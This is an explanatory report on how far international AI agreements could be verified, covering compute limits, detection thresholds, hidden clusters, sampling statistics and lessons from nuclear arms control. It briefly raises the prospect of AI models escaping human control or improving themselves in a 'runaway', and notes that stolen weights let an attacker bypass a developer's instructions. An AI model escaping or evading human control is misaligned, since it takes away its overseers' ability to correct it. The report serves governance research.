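# Verifying International AI Agreements: How Large a Violation Can Be Detected

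## What an AI agreement would limit and how it could be checked

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit how states build or use the most capable AI models. Researchers have drafted several, mainly out of concern that future models could help people make weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control. No such agreement is in force, and the current talks between the United States and China concern incident alerts and testing practices, according to bdnews24's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A state that accepts a limit will want evidence that its rivals are keeping to it too, and the process of getting that evidence is called verification. The party that checks is called the verifier, and the party that has to show its compliance is called the prover. In a treaty between two great powers, each state would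 have both roles.

Proposed checks are much better at detecting large violations than small ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A negotiator therefore needs to know whether violations too small to detect could still do harm. Missing 100 chips does not matter if they cannot do anything dangerous, but a search that reliably finds only much larger data centres is not much use if 100 chips can run a stolen copy of a dangerous model.

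### Chips, training and model weights

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, a file of up to trillions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Training is the automated process that sets those numbers. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question put to a chatbot. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and several months. Running one copy takes far fewer chips, though serving millions of users also takes a great many. Anyone who obtains the weights and enough chips to run them can use the model without having trained it.

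Training and inference both consist of arithmetic operations. One operation, such as multiplying two numbers, is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a training run is usually measured by the total number of FLOP it used. Compute is the computing power used for training and inference. It comes from AI chips, which differ from ordinary processors in their large, fast memory and circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. Because chips vary in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents, after a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia. A cluster is a set of chips that can work together on one job, and a data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters.

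Fewer chips can do the same amount of computation if they run for longer. An H100 in training performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, based on timings from Scher and colleagues. At that rate, 100,000 H100s perform nearly 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a day. A cluster of 100 would need 1,000 days to do the same work.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists that advises the United Nations, gives five reasons in *Verification of Frontier AI* for regulating chips, even though models also depend on data and algorithms (the methods of training): frontier AI requires compute; large amounts of compute are detectable because they fill buildings; chips can be withheld, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy; chips can be counted and their speed measured; and few firms make them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues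 also identify compute as the input that states can most easily control in ways others can verify, because it is a physical asset. Electricity is physical too, but it has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would mean intruding on many activities unrelated to AI.

Chips are expensive, which helps the verifier. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $3 million for 100 and $3 billion for 100,000, excluding the building. It also helps that a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the fast memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Scher and colleagues concede that China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage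 may not last.

The drawback of regulating chips is that it only indirectly limits what a model can do, which is the actual worry. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research, published in March 2026, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capabilities. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settle for compute because no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

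### Five kinds of rule, and how small a breach can be

The simplest rule caps the number of operations a party may use to train a model. Breaking the cap takes an enormous amount of computing, and the owner of 100 hidden chips would have to run them for years. The cap is therefore the rule that best tolerates gaps in what a verifier can detect. But a violator could combine many smaller hidden sites to exceed the cap. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a training run spread over many distant clusters of 5,000 chips each, and they think a state that already had the chips could probably hide every cluster. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to split training across sites with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that checks must reach small data centres as well as large ones.

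An agreement might also, or instead, oblige developers to declare their training runs. In the version that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips checks for the notification before granting access. The MIRI draft would also require the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP before the run starts. Hiding a whole run is as hard as hiding the chips, but misreporting details of a declared run can be much easier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the RAND Corporation, gives the example of a rule about training data. The paper's methods could confirm that 90 per cent of the data met the rule, but not necessarily that all of it did, because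 adding a small forbidden portion takes very little compute.

Other rules would apply to finished models. States might have to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it widely, filter users' requests and the model's answers, or suspend its use while the risks look unmanageable. A verifier would find it easier to detect a service with millions of users, which needs many chips and leaves many traces, than a single team using a model to plan a cyberattack. Baker and colleagues restrict their scheme to large-scale use and acknowledge that this leaves a gap, since a frontier model may be dangerous even if it isn't deployed at scale.

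Limits on research are even harder to protect from small breaches. The MIRI draft would restrict work on more efficient training methods, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them, because a cap on compute stops being effective if developers keep learning to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. One secret project with similar success would make a dangerous training run possible on a cluster that had been seven times too small, both for the developer and for anyone else who learned the method. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and it proposes interviewing them, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk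 organisations. That is a manageable number of people to watch, though interviews give much less definite evidence than a count of chips.

Containment of weights would require the holders of a dangerous model to keep its weights inside secured data centres. It is the rule that a single leaked copy can defeat, because the recipient can make more copies and no inspector can recover them all. The MIRI draft reflects this limit in its treatment of models whose developers have already published the weights. It does not prohibit their use and bans only large amounts of further training. Containment also matters for deployment rules. According to MIRI, overseeing every running copy of a model may be feasible if its weights stay secure in a small number of data centres, but no existing defence stops a determined attacker who has the weights from bypassing the developer's instructions to the model.

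### Four questions for the verifier

Different as these rules are, a verifier would face much the same problem with most of them, namely finding out what computing took place and with which models, data and code. Baker and colleagues start from a scheme that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material and adapt it to AI. Provers first declare, confidentially, which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The verifier then has four things to establish:

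1. Did the declared computing happen as the prover described it?
2. Does it comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared clusters do anything else besides?
4. Are there clusters that the prover did not declare?

A prover might falsely describe a forbidden training run as ordinary chatbot traffic. To catch this, the verifier has to test the prover's account of the computing, for instance by repeating part of it. A prover might also truthfully report releasing a model and hope nobody notices that it lacked approval, which the verifier would catch by examining the model or the paperwork. To rule out undeclared work on declared clusters, the verifier needs compute accounting, which means checking that the reported jobs add up to all the computing the data centre could have done. The verifier also has to search for undeclared clusters, including secret buildings, unreported equipment inside known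 ones, and chips that one owner has scattered over many places.

If the verifier gets a satisfactory answer to all four, no large-scale violation took place. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" as using thousands of high-end chips over several months. They chose that scope partly because smaller limits would bring inspectors into ordinary businesses and even people's homes.

A state that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of the four checks, and it will pick the weakest. Suppose a verifier would catch 95 per cent of false declarations, of rule-breaking in declared work and of unreported jobs on declared clusters, but only 30 per cent of secret clusters. The regime would then have about a 30 per cent chance of catching a well-informed cheat, and spending more on the other three checks would not raise it. A state could also split a violation, doing half of it on spare capacity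 in a declared data centre and half in a hidden one, so that each part is smaller than the verifier looks for. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as designing each of the two searches to detect violations half the size of the one the agreement is meant to exclude.

The search for hidden clusters appears to be the weak check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on controlling chips that inspectors already know about than on finding the rest. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks. Technical work often sets the problem aside. For instance, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to record all the traffic in and out of a data centre so that the prover can later match it to declared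 work. The paper uses the same four-part division and puts undeclared computing resources "fully outside of the scope". Dividing up research this way is reasonable, and Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that work on detection would bring the quickest gains. However, a negotiator can learn nothing about secret data centres from a strong result about declared ones.

All of these methods are proposals, largely untested between rival states. They include the six layers of checks that Baker and colleagues assemble from chip security features, monitoring devices and human sources. Experts disagree widely about the methods' prospects. Harack and colleagues believe that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The UN board reports expert estimates for checks built into hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars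 to "total impossibility".

### Compute thresholds, detection thresholds and errors

In this field, "threshold" refers to two different quantities that are often confused. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement forbids an activity or requires monitoring of it, and negotiators can set it wherever they like. A detection threshold is the smallest violation that a particular check will find with the required probability. It depends on instruments, access and the cheat's skill at hiding, so negotiators cannot lower it just by writing a smaller number into the agreement.

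The gap between an agreement's limit and the smallest violation a verifier can detect can be very wide. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, 625 times that limit, if nobody is deliberately concealing them. For clusters between those sizes, the verifier would have to rely on sales records, informants and the cooperation of the other side's police. Scher and colleagues expect the MIRI draft's limit to be challenging to enforce. An agreement may also state its limit as a total number of operations, while a search finds chips or buildings, so a hidden cluster below the detection threshold can still break the limit if it runs for long enough.

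A detection threshold includes a probability because every check can go wrong in two ways: it can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm when there was none. For example, if a declared data centre has 10,000 chips and the verifier's meters can measure total computing to within about 2 per cent, a secret job on 100 of the chips accounts for only 1 per cent and can't be distinguished from measurement error. If the verifier treats any discrepancy above half a per cent as a violation, it will keep accusing honest operators. If it waits for a discrepancy of 5 per cent, honest operators are safe from false accusations, but a cheat can use several hundred chips with little risk of detection. Unless its meters improve, the verifier can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. How many missed violations it can accept depends on what a cheat could do with those few hundred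 chips.

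## Deciding which violations must be caught: standards from earlier arms control

Negotiators of earlier arms control agreements also had to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. In early 1963, one of the main disagreements between the United States and the Soviet Union over a complete ban on nuclear tests was how many times a year each could send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three visits, while the United States wanted seven.

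### Three inspections or seven

American officials were confident that they could detect tests in the atmosphere and the oceans from outside Soviet territory. Underground tests were harder to detect because a seismograph cannot always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that the US government believed the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests of less than five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would therefore have to visit the site when a reading seemed suspicious. In an oral history published by ADST (2016), an American participant recalled that his side would accept no plan without such visits because it wanted the ban "to be foolproof".

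Seven visits a year could not have guaranteed catching a secret nuclear test. Suppose seismographs picked up 100 tremors a year that might have been explosions, and inspectors chose which ones to visit at random. Three visits would have had a 3 per cent chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and seven visits a 7 per cent chance. If the Soviet Union had needed ten secret tests to develop a useful weapon, three visits would have had a 27 per cent chance of reaching at least one, and seven a 53 per cent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious sites first. But whether three or seven visits were enough still depended on two questions that seismologists could not answer, namely how many tests would have mattered and how much risk of missing them a government would accept.

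An article in War on the Rocks recommends the history of the nuclear test ban talks to anyone designing limits on AI. It concludes that each number of inspections proposed was a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. According to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960 and the Soviet Union proposed three. Moscow withdrew the idea in 1961, claiming that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", then said in February 1963 that it might accept two or three. By then Washington had come down to seven. A newspaper report from April 1963, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a Western compromise believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials also disagreed among themselves about how many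 inspections they needed.

The dispute ended without agreement on a number of inspections. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would permit none, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* shows that he would still accept "black boxes" (sealed automatic seismic stations). The negotiators settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors. Underground testing continued, because the governments could not agree on how to catch small underground tests and gave up limiting large ones as well.

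It is also hard to know how much of the American demand for inspections, then or later, reflected real doubt about compliance, because a government that does not want a limit can ask for more certainty than any check could give. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, cites the chief US negotiator in the arms talks of the early 1970s. He wrote that President Nixon had told his delegation to insist on on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads, and that Nixon must have known Moscow would almost certainly refuse.

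### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, American officials adopted the standard that a treaty was "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the risk (Woolf 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress). A violation was militarily significant if it might undermine the security of a party to the treaty.

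This standard tolerates some cheating. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, the Carter administration conceded that a few violations of the SALT II treaty might go undetected, but maintained that it would discover, in time to react, any violation big enough to change the nuclear balance. The treaty would have allowed each side 2,250 missiles and bombers, so 20 hidden missiles would have added less than 1 per cent to the Soviet force. Aspin (1979), in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, likewise argued that American surveillance was ample to detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage, which is a much weaker claim than being able to detect any violation.

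*SALT II* (1979), from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, considered verification adequate if timely discovery was likely enough to deter a significant violation. It also showed why a large violation is hard to hide. A new strategic weapon has to go through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and American sensors could observe every stage except research. Even if the chance of detection at each of the other four stages were only 50 per cent, the weapon would have about a 6 per cent chance (0.5<sup>4</sup>) of escaping notice at all four. The process would take at least about ten years, which would leave plenty of time to respond. But the calculation assumes that the four chances are independent, and a state that is good at hiding its tests may well be good at hiding its factories too.

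Officials in the Reagan administration considered this standard too lax. Woolf recounts that they believed the Soviet Union had violated treaties even where it gained no military advantage, and that ignoring such violations hurt the United States politically. They therefore called for "effective" verification, which meant detecting militarily significant violations in time to counter them, as well as lesser violations that might warrant a political response. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, an advocacy paper, attacked the idea that a violation doesn't matter if it brings no significant advantage.

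The best-known definition of effective verification comes from Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control. As the Carnegie Endowment (2020) paraphrases it, a verifier has to discover cheating early enough to respond before the cheater gains a strategic advantage. Nitze applied much the same test in January 1988, when he defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before the Senate. The treaty banned an entire class of ground-launched missiles, so hiding even one was a violation. Yet *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported that Nitze told the senators no regime could guarantee that the Soviet Union had no hidden missiles. He claimed that the Soviets could keep a militarily significant secret force only "at great cost and risk". In testimony that Woolf quotes, he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence". William Colby, a former director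 of the CIA, also conceded that the Soviets could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force", according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

Woolf finds the two standards quite similar in practice, and Nitze's testimony supports her. The INF Treaty's legal limit was zero missiles, but under either standard, officials promised to catch only violations large enough to provide a militarily useful force. The stricter standard differed in also calling for a response to smaller violations that officials happened to find.

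Both standards assume that a timely response is possible. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s doubted that their government had the weapons or the political will to respond to Soviet violations, and some concluded that no amount of monitoring could make the treaties worthwhile. The Heritage Foundation's later *Verification and the New START Treaty* likewise argues that good verification also depends on being able to deny a violator the benefits of cheating.

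The same violation can also matter more at some times than at others. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads and had no verification provisions. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it, and that the United States planned to reduce its weapons whatever Russia did. In 1982, extra Russian warheads would have been alarming. Verification returned with the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia had offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year, but without verification.

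### How nuclear inspectors put numbers on the standard

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, need to know how many containers to open and how often to return. The terms "militarily significant", "high confidence" and "in time" are too vague for this, so the IAEA replaces them with quantities, which the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines.

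A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device. Unlike a critical mass, it allows for material lost in processing. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
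| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the state has already built and tested all the facilities it needs and has finished every other part of the bomb. The IAEA uses them to decide how quickly it must notice missing material, so inspectors need to check a store of plutonium metal more often than one of low-enriched uranium.

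The inspection goal at each facility has two components. The quantity component covers the work needed to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more over an accounting period. The timeliness component covers more frequent checks for a sudden removal of that amount. Planners can also set a detection probability, the required chance that the checks would reveal a diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. It need not be close to 100 per cent. In one of the IAEA's examples, inspectors count the fresh fuel and then verify it with a 50 per cent chance of detecting a gross defect, such as an item with most of its material missing.

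The quantity component does not require inspectors to rule out the loss of 4 kg of plutonium, although two such losses in successive periods would add up to a significant quantity. The IAEA also exempts tiny amounts at the state's request, such as the few grams inside a measuring instrument. It accepts these gaps to concentrate on quantities that could make a bomb.

### Why small violations cost more to find

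The required probability and the size of the violation together determine how many items an inspector has to check. Imagine a store full of sealed containers of plutonium, and suppose that the owner has secretly emptied a fraction f of them. An inspector who opens one at random has a probability of 1 − f of finding it full. The probability that two containers in a row are full is (1 − f)<sup>2</sup>, and the probability that all of n containers are full is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. The inspector therefore finds at least one empty container with probability

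P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

Rearranging the formula gives the number of containers to open, n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f).

| Fraction falsified | Checks for a 50% chance of detection | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

A 95 per cent chance of detection always takes close to 3/f checks, so a violation one-tenth the size takes ten times as many. Raising the chance from 50 to 95 per cent more than quadruples the number of checks.

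In the formula, the number of items to inspect depends on the fraction falsified, so large stores are harder to check than small ones. If each container holds 1 kg of plutonium, a cheat needs to empty eight to obtain a significant quantity. That is 1 per cent of a store of 800 containers but 0.1 per cent of a store of 8,000, where the inspector has to open about ten times as many containers to have the same chance of detecting the loss. (The formula slightly overstates the number to open in both cases, because a real inspector would not open the same container twice. The exact figures are about 250 and 2,500.) The same would hold for AI if a verifier sampled records of the jobs that data centres had run. A secret job that used 1 per cent of a country's declared computing this year would use only 0.1 per cent once the country had built ten times as many chips.

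The formula also assumes that the inspector chooses containers at random and that the owner cannot predict the choice. An owner who knows which containers the inspector will open can empty the others with no chance of detection, even if n is very large.

It also assumes that testing a container always gives the right answer. If a test recognises only half of the falsified containers, the inspector needs about twice as many tests. False alarms become a serious problem when the violation is small. If a test wrongly flags one genuine container in 1,000, an inspector looking for a violation of 0.1 per cent has to run 2,995 tests, and an honest owner has a 95 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm. The inspector would need a second, more accurate test to resolve the alarms, and would have to expect suspicion and argument in the meantime. More checks would also expose more of what the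 owner legitimately keeps secret.

A cheat could also take 1 per cent of the plutonium from every container instead of emptying a few. Every container would then hold less than declared, so sampling more of them would not solve the problem. The inspector would need an instrument that measures the contents to better than 1 per cent.

### What a list of declared items leaves out

Sampling works only on items that the prover has declared. An inspector who opens every container in every declared store still has no chance of finding plutonium in a building that the prover did not declare.

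Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Even perfect checks on the declared material could have missed this programme.

In 1993, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in several states, the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which aimed to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. The IAEA now looks for diversion of declared material, secret production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Its analysts also work out the routes by which a state could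 acquire a significant quantity, and a single route can involve all three. In one IAEA example, a state takes used fuel from a declared store, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared site.

For a state with both agreements in force, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material has remained in peaceful use if it evaluates all the relevant information it has and finds no indications of diversion or undeclared activity. This is weaker evidence than a sample with a known detection probability, because the state may simply have hidden its activities well. Similarly, an AI verifier could calculate its chance of catching a false entry in the prover's declaration, but would have to estimate its chance of noticing that a secret data centre was missing from it.

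### Weapons with no useful minimum

Biological weapons are hard to fit into this scheme. A bacterium that divides every half hour multiplies a millionfold in ten hours if it has enough nutrients, so a large stock can be grown from a single vial. A significant quantity for a dangerous pathogen would therefore have to be close to zero, and the number of checks in the sampling formula grows without limit as f approaches zero.

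The individual checks are also less conclusive. War on the Rocks draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare biological weapons with missiles in silos. A silo is large, immobile and has one obvious purpose. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. These features made it harder to agree on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, as did disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The convention still has no standing international verification system.

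AI computing shares features with both. A large cluster is relatively easy to observe, like a silo, but it can train a forbidden model one day and run permitted research or a commercial chatbot the next. Model weights are more like the vial, because anyone who has one copy can make more.

### Whether compute has a significant quantity

To adapt the IAEA's method to AI, negotiators would need to specify how large a violation they want to catch, how soon and with what probability. They can choose the probability much as the IAEA does for plutonium, but the size and time are harder to set.

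A nuclear bomb needs enough plutonium to sustain a chain reaction, and no improvement in design will reduce that amount to a few grams. Experts can disagree about whether 8 kg is the right figure for a significant quantity, but physics limits the range of plausible figures. There is no agreed minimum amount of compute that makes a model dangerous, and, according to War on the Rocks, any figure would become outdated as algorithms improved.

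The size of a significant violation also depends on the harm that the parties fear. If each state mainly wants to prevent its rival from gaining a military or economic lead, the missile standards fit fairly well, because a little extra computing makes little difference to the balance between states with millions of chips each. The standards fit much worse if the states fear that a model will help someone build a biological weapon or that it will escape human control, because a model that could do either would be dangerous on 100 chips, however many chips everyone else had.

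An AI violation could be much quicker than a secret missile programme, leaving less time to detect it and respond. Suppose that a hidden training run takes four months and that a verifier has an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing it each month. The chance of detection before the run ends is about 94 per cent. But if the other states need two months to agree on a response and carry it out, only the first two months count, and the chance of detection in time falls to 75 per cent. War on the Rocks raises the possibility that a large enough lead in AI would be decisive and permanent. If so, a state that learned of the violation after the model was in use might have no way to respond.

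Negotiators could still pick a figure for compute and treat it as a significant quantity, but unlike the 8 kg figure for plutonium, it would need regular revision. Suppose a dangerous training run today would use 1 per cent of all declared computing. A verifier would then need 299 random checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding such a run hidden among the declared jobs. If the compute such a run needs halves every year because of better methods, the verifier will need about 2,400 checks after three years. If total declared computing also doubles every year, the verifier will need about 19,000.

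## Setting a limit on computing power

Researchers have proposed limits on training compute that differ by up to a factor of 1,000. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan to move all frontier development into one international organisation, would forbid them above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) proposes the same limit to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would stop large training runs worldwide, but does not set a threshold.

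The table also includes the looser scope that Baker and colleagues chose for their verification scheme. Some proposals limit both a cluster's speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s), and the total number of operations in a training run. About 1,000 H100s have a combined top speed of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Approval, registration or scrutiny above | Limits on clusters |
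|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of existing models | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Registration above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure of their own | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as an example | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Ban above 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, licence above 10<sup>17</sup> |
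| *Keep the Future Human* | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Ban on running a model above 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, regular permission for clusters above 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Baker and colleagues | None | None | Checks aimed at thousands of chips in use for months |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. Their comparison also lists a ban at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose paper mentions that number only as one that regulatory proposals often cite as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute a licence requirement at 10<sup>25</sup> to Aguirre, but in his example companies would only have to enter the run in a US government database. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, had a similar requirement above 10<sup>26</sup>.

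### What each limit is meant to prevent

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AI that can do AI research, because such a system could find ways to train stronger models on fewer chips. Since nobody knows how much training would produce one, they set the limit slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP). They expect models under the limit to be safe with the methods of that time, and they want the margin to allow for some later improvement in those methods. Stopping early also makes verification easier. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which requires more intrusive checks.

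The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for a limit below what states already have. It capped the size of warships at a level that forced its members to scrap dozens of them. The MIRI draft is less strict because it leaves existing models in use. Between 50 and 100 of them had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and the lower limit on further training is meant to keep them from improving much. New training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues set the lower figure at a level that hobbyists would not reach by accident and where models had so far appeared harmless.

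Aguirre has a narrower aim, which is to prevent a "runaway" in which AI systems improve themselves until nobody can control them. He concedes that his cap might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems, and that a compute cap would have to be quite low to prevent human-level AI from disrupting society. For systems below the cap, he relies on safety standards and on strict legal liability, which would fall most heavily on AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous at once. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. A developer could use twice as much and still comply with a limit of 10<sup>27</sup>. That limit alone would therefore give little protection to a government that mainly fears AI will help people make biological weapons.

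Baker and colleagues based their scope on how far inspections could reasonably reach, and made no judgment about which models are dangerous.

### From a limit to the size of a hidden cluster

A limit in FLOP does not tell an inspector how large a building to look for. To find out, one has to divide the limit by the speed of the hidden chips:

time in seconds = FLOP / (number of chips × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × utilisation)

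An H100 can perform at most 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent, 1,000 H100s need 10<sup>24</sup> / (1,000 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4) seconds to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is about 2.5 million seconds or 29 days. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table.

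| Total training compute | 100 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 292 days | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 8 years | 292 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Grok 4) | 400 years | 40 years | 4 years | 146 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 800 years | 80 years | 8 years | 292 days |

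Suppose a verifier wants to catch any secret run that could break the limit within 292 days. If the limit is 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the verifier has to find hidden clusters of 100,000 H100s. The cluster size falls to 1,000 at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and to 100 at 10<sup>24</sup>. A stricter limit leaves more room for error about what is dangerous, but the verifier has to search for much smaller clusters. Baker and colleagues' scope corresponds to roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, since 3,000 H100s would perform about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days.

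Under assumptions that Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic", every run would be 2.5 times faster than in the table. They assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Their draft treaty counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer could not stay under the limit by switching to shorter numbers. But a developer who broke the limit could use 8-bit numbers to finish sooner, and a cautious verifier should probably plan for that.

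Very long secret runs may be less of a worry than they appear in the table, because training methods go out of date. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold every year, and a project cannot change its methods partway through, it does best to start about 11 months before it needs the model. Starting earlier would give it more computing time, but not enough to make up for using older, less efficient methods. If an agreement slowed research, however, old methods would stay competitive for longer, and a slow run on a few hidden chips would become more worthwhile.

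Limits on speed and on total compute can reinforce each other. Under the MIRI draft, an owner could keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s unregistered. That cluster would need five years to reach the draft's training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, or two years on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. The draft's limit on further training of existing models, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, is much less protected, because the same 16 chips would reach it in six months, or in about ten weeks on the faster assumptions. *A Narrow Path* bans clusters faster than 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would take eight years to reach the amount of training compute that the plan bans, so the speed limit is the stricter of the two for any single cluster.

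### Better methods make a fixed limit weaker

A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP permits stronger models every year, because developers get more from the same compute by improving model design, the training process and the data. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. The estimate measures capability by how well language models predict text.

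Other estimates are higher. One based on models' scores on a range of tests puts the fall at about sixfold a year. Estimates run from 16-fold to 60-fold for catching up, where a developer matches what an earlier model could do. Catching up is plausibly easier than going first, because a follower knows the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and can train on the earlier model's answers.

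If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in 1 / log<sub>10</sub>(r) years. The last column of the table shows how many chips a project would need two years from now to do in the same time what takes 10,000 chips today.

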